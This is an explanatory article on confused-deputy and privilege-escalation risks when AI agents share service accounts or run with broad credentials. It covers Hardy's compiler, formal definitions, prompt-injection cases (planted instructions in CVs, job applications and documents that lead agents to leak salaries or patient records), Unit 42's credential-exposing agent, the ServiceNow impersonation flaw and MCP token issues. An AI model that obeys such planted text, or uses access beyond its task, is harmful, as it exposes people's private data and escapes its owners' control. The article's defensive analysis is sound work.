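# Confused-deputy and privilege-escalation risks when AI agents share service accounts and write without approval

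## The confused deputy and the terms of access control

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a party that lacks that authority. Security engineers have known about the problem since at least the 1970s, and it has returned with AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a database connection or an email account. An agent needs credentials to do anything useful, and those credentials often allow more than the person or the text behind a given action was entitled to do. Privilege escalation occurs when a party gains the use of permissions that nobody granted it. In May, CISA (2026), the United States' cybersecurity agency, named privilege escalation among the risks of agentic AI in joint guidance with the NSA and partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance includes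 a confused-deputy scenario, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from a short paper of 1988. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX, and the trouble unfolded like this:

1. Engineers had extended the compiler to collect statistics about which language features people used. It wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To make that possible, the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
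2. The billing records sat in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.
3. Anyone who ran the compiler could ask for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One user had learned the name of the billing file and supplied that.
4. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler held the license, and opened the file.
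5. Debugging output overwrote the billing information.

The operating system correctly determined that the compiler had permission to write to (SYSX)BILL, but it did not check whether the user who had supplied the name did too. The request contained no information about the user's permission.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from both its license and the user, who lends authority to a program by running it. The engineers meant the compiler to use the license to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular write. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) generalise the point in *Capability Myths Demolished*. Where a system keeps the names of resources separate from the right to use them, a party can name a resource without having the right to use it.

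The obvious patches do not work. Refusing any file outside the user's directory would block output that users had good reasons to send elsewhere. Refusing files in SYSX would block users who had legitimate access to that directory, which did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Protecting only (SYSX)BILL would leave every other sensitive file in the directory exposed. Tymshare did add a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that names a file and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's account, the output code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong later, when somebody granted the license for an unrelated purpose.

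### The vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary for such cases predates Hardy. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a *principal* as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and hence as the unit of accountability. A person, an agent or a service can be a principal if somebody can state and check its permissions. A hotel guest, for example, is a principal. *Authentication* means verifying who a principal is, as the receptionist does by comparing the guest's face with a passport. *Authorization* determines what the principal may do, so a guest whose identity has been confirmed may be allowed into room 214 and the pool but not room 215.

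A *service account* is an account for software rather than a person, with its own credentials and permissions. The hotel's nightly billing program, for example, uses one to log in to the card-payment system. A *token* is a piece of data that proves to a system that its holder may do certain things, much like a guest's key card. *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) models a token as a set of privileges that its holder can exercise. Anyone who finds the key card can open the room, and a token modeled this way has the same weakness. A token's *scope* is the set of operations and resources that it allows. The key card's scope is entry to room 214 and the pool until Sunday noon.

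*Ambient authority* is permission that applies to every request a program makes, whoever or whatever prompted the request. A caretaker with a master key has this kind of authority, because the key opens every door whether the manager or a stranger sent him there. Tymshare's compiler held its license in the same way. The usual safeguard is *least privilege*, also from Saltzer and Schroeder, which holds that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. For example, a cleaner who works on the third floor should get a card that opens only that floor.

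A party's *effective authority* is everything it can bring about, directly or through others. A stranger without a key has effective authority over every room in a building if he can send the caretaker to any door. Privilege escalation exploits the gap between what a party is permitted to do and what it can bring about, and the confused deputy is one form of it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the older cases. On multi-user systems, a user may exploit a bug to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to gain an administrator's powers (vertical escalation). On Android phones, an app without permission to read the phone's location may obtain it through the system settings app, which is a confused deputy. Two apps may also collude to leak a password that neither could leak alone, because one can read it and the other can reach the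 internet.

### From request to effect

An agent works in a loop. A user types a request, and the software around the language model combines it with the agent's stored memory and a record of what the agent has done so far. The software passes this text to the model, which responds with a message to the user or a *tool call*, consisting of a tool name and argument values. The model cannot execute the call itself, so the software does so using credentials that the software holds. The system behind the tool then returns data or changes something. The software adds the result to the record, and the loop starts again.

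Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the model's step as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

Here a_t is the action at step t, f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the sequence of earlier actions and their results, and M_t is the memory. The tilde means that the action is drawn at random from a distribution the model computes from p, Tr_{t−1} and M_t. The running example is a cooking assistant that a user asks to find a healthy recipe and order the ingredients. It searches a recipe database, asks which dish the user prefers, checks the pantry and orders what is missing.

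The formula does not include permissions. The prompt, the recipe from a stranger's website and last month's notes all influence the same model output. The system that receives the resulting tool call gets a valid credential but no information about which input led to the call. Tymshare's operating system lacked much the same information when the compiler tried to open a file.

*Prompt injection* exploits this arrangement by placing text that the model follows as an instruction in material an agent reads. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it. The model may then approve the CV. He compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text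 typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database can treat a marked value only as data. A language model has no equivalent way to separate data from instructions, because it predicts the next token (here a fragment of text, not a credential) from all the text so far. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem.

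*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies three differences from the operating-system case. The decision procedure is probabilistic and depends on the prompt. The chain of authority runs through people, operators, sub-agents and services. And the hostile request arrives as content inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas Hardy's attacker made an explicit request. This last difference allows many more people to attempt an attack, because they only need to get a sentence into something the agent reads, while Hardy's user had to run the compiler.

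Outside text can contain harmless instructions, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection (one that arrives through outside material) only if it came from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task.

### The formal condition

For the confused deputy, Siu and colleagues give a separate and very compact condition. Let R be the set of permissions, written as pairs, so that (user A, calendar A) ∈ R says that user A may access calendar A. The agent has pairs of its own. When the agent accesses some target for an authenticated user, it is a confused deputy if

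(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R.

In words: the user has no permission on the target, the agent has it, and the agent acts.

Suppose an employee logs in and asks a company's agent to show all salaries. The salaries are in the human-resources (HR) database, which the employee has no permission to access, so (employee, HR database) ∉ R. The agent needs the database for its administrative work, so (agent, HR database) ∈ R. If the agent runs the query, both halves of the condition hold. Authentication worked, since the system correctly identified the employee. The failure was using the agent's permissions instead of the employee's. The same condition describes Hardy's case, with the Tymshare user in place of the employee, the compiler in place of the agent and (SYSX)BILL in place of the database.

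The pairs in R do not distinguish between operations, which matters for agents that write. The condition cannot represent an employee who may read a customer record but not change it, and who works through an agent that may do both. Gallo's definition can, because it treats a privilege as an operation together with a resource, so (read, record) and (write, record) are different privileges. It also requires that the user send the deputy a request and that the deputy exercise the privilege *as a consequence* of that request.

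### Three situations under one name

The literature uses the term loosely. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses "confused deputy" for an agent steered by injected content toward an attacker's goal, a case that Siu and colleagues' condition does not describe. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) also starts from an attacker who induces misuse, but in the same paragraph moves to agents whose permissions are too broad or last too long. These papers describe at least three situations, which differ in who lacks the permission.

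**An unauthorized requester** lacks a permission that the agent has, as in the salary example. The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate this. When a patient logs in and asks about his history, the model calls a tool that fetches records by patient number. The tool doesn't check that the number belongs to the logged-in patient, so a patient obtained someone else's record by asking for a different number. Quarkslab then added a line to the model's standing instructions that restricted it to the current patient, and the same request failed. It succeeded again when the patient put it in a document and gave that to the assistant.

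The second attack is clearly a prompt injection, but the situation is the same as in the first, because the patient still wanted a record he had no right to. The channel used for the attack does not change that. Quarkslab ran the test on Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024. A newer model might well have resisted the document, but the tool would have been just as open. Siu and colleagues' condition covers both versions, since (patient, other patient's record) ∉ R in each.

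In the **unauthorized author** case, the user has the permission, but the author of some text that the agent read does not. In the HR database example, the user could be a payroll manager who may see every salary. She asks the agent to summarise a folder of job applications. One applicant has planted an instruction in his letter, and the agent follows it, reads the salary table and sends him a copy. Because (payroll manager, HR database) ∈ R, the first half of the formal condition is false, so by that condition no confused deputy has read the table. The applicant had no right to see any of the salaries, but the condition doesn't include him because the only person it covers is the authenticated user.

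The gap is only in the definition, since the wider framework does cover the case. Siu and colleagues would classify it as indirect prompt injection, because the applicant is not an authenticated source and reading out salaries does not serve the task of summarising letters. Other authors do call it a confused deputy. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, treats the web content as the less-privileged party. It places the ambiguity in what the user intended, whereas in the traditional case the ambiguity was about whom the deputy was serving. Gallo's definition could include or exclude the case, depending on whether a planted sentence counts as a request that its author "sends".

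*Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) defines an action as privilege escalation if *any* principal who influenced it lacks permission for it. A document's author influences what an agent does after reading it, to the extent that the action depends on the document's contents. For example, a user called Ava asks an agent to create an event, which she has permission to do. If the agent has also read an external document whose author lacks permission to create the event, that author counts as an influence and the system refuses. Nobody has to judge whether the document was malicious. *Conflux* also argues that information about authorship has to come from outside the model. Suppose two runs have the same request and identical document text, but an authorized colleague wrote the document in one run and an attacker wrote it in the other. A fixed rule based only on the text must treat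 both runs alike, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the colleague's.

This definition counts some ordinary office work as privilege escalation. For example, Ava might ask the agent to update a customer record with the status given in a report by her colleague Ben. Because Ben's report influences the update, both Ava and Ben need permission to make it. If Ben may not edit customer records, the agent's update counts as privilege escalation, even though Ava could have read the report and entered the status herself. Siu and colleagues would allow the update because it serves the task Ava set.

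Siu and colleagues' test is more permissive and harder to pin down. In another of their examples, text on a recipe page tells the cooking assistant which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation, although they grant that the purchase serves the task. But their combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, so it would accept this one. A system can record authorship, though not always accurately, but whether an action serves a purpose is a judgement that, as they concede, real systems can only approximate.

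**Excess authority.** In this case the agent holds more authority than its task needs, and no outsider is involved. When a user asks the cooking assistant to suggest recipes, it searches the recipe database and then, unprompted, looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. The agent has permission to read those records. If the user may read them too, the formal condition is false. There is also no escalation under Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's definition, since the only person who influenced the action was entitled to perform it. Siu and colleagues call this "capability misuse" and distinguish it from the confused deputy. It violates least privilege, because an assistant that suggests recipes does not need medical records.

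The line between a confused deputy and an overprivileged program is not always clear. If the assistant had opened records that the user could not open, the case would have met the letter of the formal condition, even though the user never asked for those records. Gallo's causal requirement is of limited help here, because the user's request started the run. It seems better to reserve "confused deputy" for cases where some party gets the use of authority it lacks, and to call an agent that strays into other records on its own an overprivileged program.

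Excess authority still contributes to the other two situations, and Hardy's compiler shows how much. The compiler needed to write only one file in SYSX, (SYSX)STAT, but its license covered all of them. If the license had covered only that file, the billing data would have survived. But a user could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output and wiped out the statistics, and Hardy notes that any fix must protect this file too. Least privilege limits what a confused deputy can destroy, but the authority the job requires can still be misused.

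## What happens when several agents share one service account

When several agents share one service account, any permissions added for a new agent also go to every agent already using the account. Hardy's compiler became dangerous after a single addition of this kind.

### Why teams share accounts

The most obvious reason to reuse a service account is speed. A new account needs an owner, permissions and usually approval, while an existing one works immediately. *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* (Atwell, 2026) reports on a survey by 1Password, which sells password and access management. In the survey, about 65% of developers said their employer expected or encouraged them to use agents, but only 33% said they had a secure way to do so. Atwell thinks insecure workarounds probably come from cumbersome security procedures at companies that want engineers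 to ship code constantly.

Pilot projects are another source of shared accounts. A developer who tries out an agent on a handful of records has little reason to request a new account, so they run it under an existing one. If the trial goes well, the agent is released to real users under the same account. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, Jason Meller, a vice president at 1Password, described the usual order of events as "deployment first, governance retrofit, incident, actual policy".

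Agents sometimes share a service account because the platform assigns it by default. On Agent Runtime, Google Cloud's service for hosting agents (formerly Vertex AI Agent Engine), a developer who deploys an agent without choosing an identity gets a service account that Google manages. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, "service accounts are shared across agents." The same page explains how to add roles (bundles of permissions) to the default account when an agent needs more. Doing this for one agent gives the added permissions to every other agent in the project that uses the default account. Secrets such as API keys (passwords for software) also belong to the project, and several agents can use the same one, according to Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents*.

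Google recommends giving each agent its own identity instead, but this takes some upkeep. According to Google Cloud, an agent's identity derives from the resource that hosts it. If a team deletes an agent and deploys an identical one, the new agent is a new principal, and someone has to grant its roles again and remove the old grants. A shared account keeps its roles when an agent is replaced, which is convenient for a team that rebuilds its agents often.

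### Counting the flows

Suppose a company runs three agents with the following needs:

| Agent | Needs to read | Needs to write |
|---|---|---|
| Support | tickets, customer records | ticket replies, refunds |
| HR | salaries, leave requests | leave calendar |
| Release | source code, test results | production website, public release notes, build archive |

A *flow* is a pairing of something an agent can read with something it can write. It is a route that information could take, whether or not it ever does. If agent i can read r_i things and write w_i things, it has r_i × w_i flows. With separate accounts, the support agent has 2 × 2 = 4 flows, the HR agent has 2 × 1 = 2 and the release agent has 2 × 3 = 6, for a total of 12.

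Now put all three on one account. The account must hold the union of what the agents need, meaning every permission that at least one of them requires. Because the needs in the table do not overlap, the union is simply the sum:

(r_1 + r_2 + r_3) × (w_1 + w_2 + w_3) = 6 × 6 = 36

The shared account allows every agent all 36 flows, so the HR agent, which needed 2, gains 34 more. A fourth agent with two reads and two writes of its own would add 4 flows on a separate account, but would take the shared account from 36 to 64. In general, n agents with r reads and w writes each, and no overlap, have n × r × w flows in total on separate accounts and n² × r × w on a shared one. Two agents with identical needs gain no new flows by sharing.

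The most serious new flows are those that carry private data to a place where outsiders can read it. Outsiders can read ticket replies, the website and the release notes, and everything the agents read is private except perhaps the test results. By this measure, 11 of the 24 new flows could leak something. Salaries could go into a ticket reply, source code to a customer, and customer records into the release notes. Test results in the leave calendar, by contrast, would puzzle the staff but do little harm.

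The salary case shows how sharing an account creates a confused deputy. A customer has no permission to read salaries, so the first half of Siu and colleagues' condition, (user, target) ∉ R, is true whichever account the support agent uses. With a separate account, the agent has no permission either, so the second half is false and the salary database will refuse the agent's requests however badly the model behaves. On the shared account, (support agent, salaries) ∈ R, so the second half is true and the company depends on the model to refuse the customer's request.

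The shared account also connects customer tickets to the production website. Text that a customer writes in a ticket could therefore influence what every visitor to the site sees, through an agent whose job was to answer questions and issue refunds.

The 36 flows are the most the account allows, and well-designed tools reduce the number possible in practice. The support agent, for example, has no tool for reading salaries or editing the website, and a tool that can only look up a ticket by number will not return a salary, whatever the account allows. But many agents have broader tools, such as one that runs database queries or one that executes code, and these can use any permissions the account has on the systems they reach. The limits on tools also exist only in the agent's own software. The salary database checks only the credential, so anyone who obtains the credential can bypass those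 limits.

Sharing routine permissions does little harm. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* suggests granting common permissions, such as writing logs or calling a model, to all agents in a project, and granting access to data to individual agents. In the example, the three agents would then share some common permissions but keep the original 12 flows between business data and business systems.

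### Logs, alarms and revocation

Suppose an agent reads the salary table at 2:05. The database log lists the reader under the name of the shared account, so an investigator cannot tell from the entry whether it was the HR agent preparing the payroll, the support agent following a planted instruction, or the release agent with a configuration bug. The entry also does not identify the person who made the original request. If each agent keeps its own record of its tool calls, the investigator can compare the times in those records with the log, provided that the agent under suspicion did not alter its record.

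Giving each agent its own identity recovers part of this information. When logging is switched on, Google's platform records both the agent and the user if the agent acts on a user's behalf, but only the agent if it acts on its own authority. A company that wants to know who asked for something therefore has to pass along the user's identity as well as give the agent its own.

Two respondents in the 1Password survey described agent failures that were slow to trace. A network administrator reported a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential, and said tracing the fault "took forever" because the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts. An IT operations executive said an agent pulled data from the wrong system because its permissions were too broad, and staff took a while to trace the resulting errors in their reports. Neither said whether the agent shared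 its account, so these cases illustrate weak attribution in general.

Sharing an account also makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an agent's actions. Meller argues that whoever authorized an agent's access should answer for what the agent does with it. In the three-agent company, an HR manager may have approved the salary permission with the HR agent in mind, but nobody decided that the support agent should have it.

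Sharing an account also makes misuse harder to detect. Monitoring software often compares an account's activity with its past behaviour. If the HR agent reads 400 salary records every payroll day, another 20 reads by the support agent will hardly show up in the account's total. If the support agent had its own account, its first attempt to read a salary would stand out, and it would also fail if the account lacked permission. An attacker who works through the release agent is similarly hard to detect, because that agent changes the website so often that one more change looks normal.

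Sharing an account also makes misuse harder to stop. Disabling identities or revoking tokens is the most common way to contain an agent, reported by 49% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Doing this to a shared account stops every agent that uses it. If the support agent misbehaves during a payroll run, the company must either interrupt payroll or leave the support agent's access in place during the investigation. Removing only the salary permission doesn't avoid the problem, because the HR agent needs that permission.

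The team can also shut down the computing environment where the suspect agent runs, as 42% of respondents reported doing. The other agents keep running, but an attacker who has already copied an ordinary token can keep using it from another machine. Revoking the shared credential would shut the attacker out, but the team would then have to give all three agents a new one.

### The default account in Google's Vertex AI

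Unit 42's *Double Agents*, which examines Vertex AI Agent Engine, is a detailed public study of an over-broad account of this kind. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for AI agents and cloud systems and advertises it in the article. The Hacker News (2026) reported the findings in March.

Unit 42 built an agent with Google's development kit and deployed it. The platform gave the agent the default service account, which Google calls a "Per-Project, Per-Product Service Agent". The researchers had written a tool into the agent that exposed the account's credentials whenever somebody called the agent. With these credentials, the researchers could act as the account without going through the model.

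The credentials gave access to systems in three places. In the customer's project, Unit 42 could list and read the contents of every Cloud Storage bucket (a container for files). In a separate project that Google runs to host the deployed agent, the researchers found deployment files containing the names of internal Google projects and storage locations. They also downloaded software images from private Google repositories and found other images there that they had not known about. Ordinary customer accounts could not open those repositories, which shows that the access came from the service account.

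The account had limits too. Unit 42 tried to open a restricted Google bucket named in one of the deployment files but was denied access. The token's scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not narrow them. However, a request on Google's platform also needs a matching permission in the access-management system, and the default account had none for those services. Unit 42 still reasonably counts the wide scopes as a weakness, because they would not block access if an administrator later granted such a permission. The highlighted storage permissions allow only reading, and Google confirmed to the researchers that separate controls prevent the account from altering its production images.

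In this study, Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself rather than tricking a well-behaved one, so a real attacker would first have to get such an agent deployed. Unit 42 considers this plausible because developers share and reuse pre-built agents. The experiment involved only one agent, so it did not test sharing directly. But Google's setup page describes the account that Unit 42 took over as the default for agents on the service. If ten agents had shared it, a malicious one could have used permissions added for the other nine.

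The default account is worse in one respect than the union of permissions in the three-agent example, which contains only permissions that some agent needs. Google set the default permissions before the customer had built any agents, and the account could read every bucket in the project even if no agent used any files.

Google's documentation supports the general finding. *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, the Chinese edition of Google Cloud's guide to access control on Vertex AI, states that the permissions of such default accounts may include read access to all of a project's Cloud Storage and to its data in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two months earlier, another security firm, XM Cyber, had reported a different way to misuse these accounts. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports that default settings in Agent Engine and a second Vertex AI product let users with few privileges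 take on the roles of the more powerful service accounts. If that is right, a powerful default account is a danger even when none of the deployed agents is malicious, because an employee with few privileges may be able to use it.

After Unit 42 shared its results, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and agents. It also changed the deployment process in its development kit, so the researchers' original code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default permissions. Google mainly advised customers to "Bring Your Own Service Account", which means replacing the default account with one that has only the permissions the agent needs.

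That advice addresses the default account's excess permissions, but it prevents sharing only if each agent gets its own account. A company that creates one custom account for its support, HR and release agents is back to 36 flows. Google now recommends per-agent identity, which avoids this. Each identity starts with little more than permission to write logs, call models and use the agent's own sessions and memories. By default, its tokens also don't work outside the agent's own environment. This would probably have stopped Unit 42 from using the stolen credentials elsewhere, though a malicious agent could still misuse them inside that environment.

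### How common shared and excessive credentials are

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. 1Password's survey ran from 26 May to 3 June 2026 and covered 1,000 full-time employees of American firms with at least 250 staff, half of them in IT or security roles and half in development or engineering.

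| Finding | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Organization relies on shared service accounts for agents | 43% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Agents often receive more access than necessary | 74% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Organization cannot clearly distinguish agent activity from human activity | 68% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Developers give agents access that persists after the task | 40% of developers | Atwell |
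| Agents access unapproved data | 41% of organizations | Atwell |
| Visibility gaps over which agents use credentials | 71% | Atwell |

The 43% is the figure closest to the subject, but it is a share of organizations, not of agents. In the same survey, 52% of organizations used workload identities, which belong to a particular running program, and 31% let agents operate under the identities of human users. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some organizations do more than one of these things. A "shared" account might also be one that an agent shares with ordinary software rather than with other agents. Even if the 228 respondents were a random sample, which is unlikely for an online survey, the margin of error would be about six percentage points either way.

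1Password's results on unapproved data are also ambiguous. Atwell writes that agents "are accessing" roughly twice as much data as they have approval for, but the accompanying chart compares the data agents are approved to access with the data they can access in practice. An agent that could open the HR files but never does would count in the chart. What agents can access matters more for shared accounts, because combining permissions widens an agent's reach whether or not the agent uses it. Respondents' confidence seems to be a poor guide to security, since half of those who called their company's approach to agents "highly secure" still reported gaps in knowing which agents use which credentials.

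The companies behind these figures benefit if the figures are alarming. 1Password published its results on 28 July. A day later, *1Password launches privileged access tools for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) described a new product that creates an account for a specific task and deletes it afterwards. The article also cites the 40% figure for persistent access, which is the problem the product addresses. The figure may still be right, but no independent survey has confirmed it, and Help Net Security's coverage draws on the same 1,000 responses.

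The survey results on harm are even harder to interpret. Among 1Password's respondents, 27% said their company had suffered a security incident or breach from overprivileged non-human identities, as did 33% of developers who use agents. These identities include service accounts and API keys that companies were using long before they had agents, so some of the incidents may have had nothing to do with AI. The higher figure among developers who use agents does not show that agents cause breaches either, because their companies may run more software or the developers may be better placed to hear about incidents.

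Neither set of published results compares companies whose agents share accounts with companies that give each agent its own. Such a comparison would help, but it would need to account for other differences, since a company that shares credentials among its agents may well be careless about security in other ways.

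## Whose permissions an agent runs with

When a person asks an agent to act, the agent can use its own permissions, those of the person who invokes it, or those of the person who built it. Giving each agent its own account shows which agent did something, but doesn't settle which of these permissions should apply.

Suppose a company has an agent that handles staff questions about pay and leave. An intern can see only her own record, while the HR director can see and change everyone's. The payroll specialist who built the agent can see every salary and change bank details.

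If the agent has its own account, that account needs enough access to serve everyone who uses the agent, so it can open all the records. When an intern asks for a colleague's salary, the database receives the request from the agent and returns the figure, unless the agent's software or the model blocks the request first. If the account can also write, the intern may be able to change the record.

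If the agent runs as whoever invokes it, the intern's request fails because the database applies her permissions. But when the HR director uses the agent, it can change every record. If she asks it to summarise a job application that contains a planted instruction, the agent may follow that instruction using her permissions. The same application would do far less harm if the intern asked for the summary.

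If the agent keeps the payroll specialist's permissions, the intern can again look up the salary, and the database log shows the specialist's name instead of hers. Everyone he shares the agent with can do the same, and can also change bank details if he gave the agent a tool for that.

| Agent runs with the rights of | Who can gain | What they can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own broad account | A user with few rights | Data and changes that the account allows and the user's own rights do not |
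| Whoever invokes it | An outsider whose text the agent reads | Whatever the invoking user may do, up to an administrator's powers |
| Its builder | Everyone the builder shares it with | Whatever the builder's connections allow |

Planted text is a danger in all three arrangements. It always gives an attacker the permissions of the agent's account in the first and the builder's permissions in the third. In the second, where the agent runs as the user, the damage depends on who is using it. Running as the user does keep insiders from gaining extra access, since the intern can obtain nothing through the agent that she could not obtain directly. Siu and colleagues in effect recommend this arrangement for their salary example.

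### Builder-owned connections in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees build agents with little or no code. Microsoft calls these employees "makers". When a maker adds a tool that has to log in to another service, the maker can supply their own credentials or require each user to sign in. Microsoft (2026) warns that if the maker's credentials are used, "every user of the agent inherits the maker's permissions", and the agent becomes a path for privilege escalation.

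Makers often do this for convenience while testing an agent, then publish it without changing the setting. Microsoft describes a help-desk agent of a kind it says many companies have. Someone on the support team connects the agent to an internal database to look up customers. The maker then decides that users don't need to sign in, because only colleagues will use the agent and the data belongs to employees. Without a sign-in, the agent cannot identify users or apply their permissions, so it has to access the database with someone else's. By Microsoft's count, this simple agent has more than half of the ten risks on its list.

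In its guidance on tool authentication, Microsoft suggests using the maker's credentials for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support team's phone number for a given postal code. It recommends user authentication when only certain people may see the data, or when the agent works on a user's behalf.

A connection judged low-risk can stay in place after that judgement no longer holds. If the maker later moves to a job with wider access, an agent that uses the maker's account may gain that access too, even if nobody edits the agent. Tymshare's compiler became dangerous in much the same way. A forgotten agent is also a danger if it remains published, because users can still call it.

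Microsoft's settings reduce the risk but leave the choice to customers. According to the same February post, a new tool in Copilot Studio uses the end user's credentials by default, and a maker who switches to their own sees a warning. (The post also says that author authentication is the default for "certain tools", so the rule seems to have exceptions.) Administrators can stop makers from using their own credentials. A Microsoft notice that itelio republished gives 25 August 2026 as this control's general availability date and says that it is off by default, so makers can still choose either kind of credential unless an administrator turns it on.

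When an administrator blocks the maker's credentials, the change immediately affects every tool of every agent in the chosen environment, according to Microsoft's instructions. Users then have to sign in to each connected service, and an agent cannot do anything for them that they lack permission to do. But agents that run on a schedule or in the background stop working, because no user is present to sign in. A company that wants a nightly payroll check must therefore leave the maker's credentials available in that environment or run the check under another account.

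### Impersonating an administrator in ServiceNow

An agent that runs with a user's permissions also has to identify that user correctly. ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use for IT support and other internal work, had a flaw in how it identified users. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a firm that sells security products for ServiceNow, reported it to the company on 23 October 2025. MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January.

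ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, can receive messages from other programs such as Slack. A program first proves itself to ServiceNow with a secret. ServiceNow then has to work out which of its account holders wrote the message, and it can do this by automatically linking the writer to an account. When ServiceNow extended the chatbot to AI agents, it added connections on which both steps were weak:

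- The secret was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where those connections were active.
- The linking step required only an email address, with no password and no second factor.

A stranger with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore use the chatbot as that administrator.

Costello calls the risk from these weaknesses alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could message the human support staff in the administrator's name, but the reply went to an address the impostor did not control. The chatbot's ordinary workflows also limited it to tasks a developer had defined in advance.

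The AI agents removed that limit. Costello found an internal workflow that would start any active agent the linked user had permission to run, even if nobody had deployed the agent to a chat channel. One example agent, which ServiceNow supplied to every customer of the application, could create records in any table, including user accounts and role assignments. In Costello's demonstration, the agent created a user account and gave it the administrator role, after which he could reset the password and log in.

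The agent asked for confirmation before each of these writes, but ServiceNow had identified the impostor as the administrator, so the impostor could confirm them. Asking the requester for approval offers no protection when the system has misidentified the requester.

Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy would not cover this case. It takes the result of authentication as given and requires that the authenticated user lack the permission, but ServiceNow had authenticated the stranger as an administrator who had it. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, another copy of the vulnerability record, classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the all-purpose agent better than the email check. The stranger could not have started the agent without the impersonation, which would have achieved little without the agent.

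ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week by replacing the shared secrets and removing the example agent. Only customers who run the product themselves had to install an update. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no known exploitation. AppOmni calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. That ranking is hard to check, and it helps AppOmni sell its own product for protecting ServiceNow agents.

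Costello's narrower warning is more useful. The repairs closed this instance, but a customer can still build an equally powerful agent or set up a connection that links accounts by email address alone. He recommends requiring a second factor whenever ServiceNow links an outside identity to an account, which would have stopped the attack before it reached any agent. He also advises companies to review agents before deployment and to switch off unused ones, since an agent only had to be active for the workflow to start it. (AppOmni had earlier shown that ServiceNow agents can recruit more powerful ones, a separate route to extra authority.)

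### Consent and tokens in the Model Context Protocol

ServiceNow's flaw was in one product, but the origin of a request can also be lost in the connections that many products share. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent's software includes an MCP client, which sends requests to an MCP server that offers tools such as file search. Often the server is a proxy that passes requests on to another company's service. MCP's security guidance describes two ways such a proxy can become a confused deputy. In both, one party accepts something from another without checking it.

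In the first, the server treats a user's consent to one client as consent to another. Take an MCP proxy that gives agents access to files in an online storage service:

1. The storage service trusts the proxy, which registered with it once and uses that single registration for all of its clients. The service therefore cannot tell one client from another.
2. A user trusts an honest client and connects it. The storage service asks her whether the proxy may open her files, and she agrees. The service leaves a marker in her browser so that it need not ask again.
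3. The proxy trusts newcomers. It lets any client register automatically, and a hostile client does so.
4. The attacker tricks the user into starting a connection for the hostile client. The proxy sends the request on under its usual registration, and the storage service, finding the marker, trusts her earlier consent and skips the question.
5. The proxy trusts the service's approval and gives the hostile client access to her files.

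The user gave the *proxy* permission to open her files for the sake of one client she knew. The storage service can't ask her about the hostile client because it can identify only the proxy. The proxy can identify each client, so it should ask the user about each new one by name before it contacts the storage service. Hardy's operating system had the same limitation as the storage service.

The second failure, token passthrough, occurs when an MCP server accepts a token issued for a different service. Suppose a calendar app holds a token that lets it read a user's appointments. If the app presents that token to an MCP server, the server may check that the token is genuine but not that it was issued for that server. The server then lets the app use its tools, although the user never authorized this. Anyone who steals the token gets the same access.

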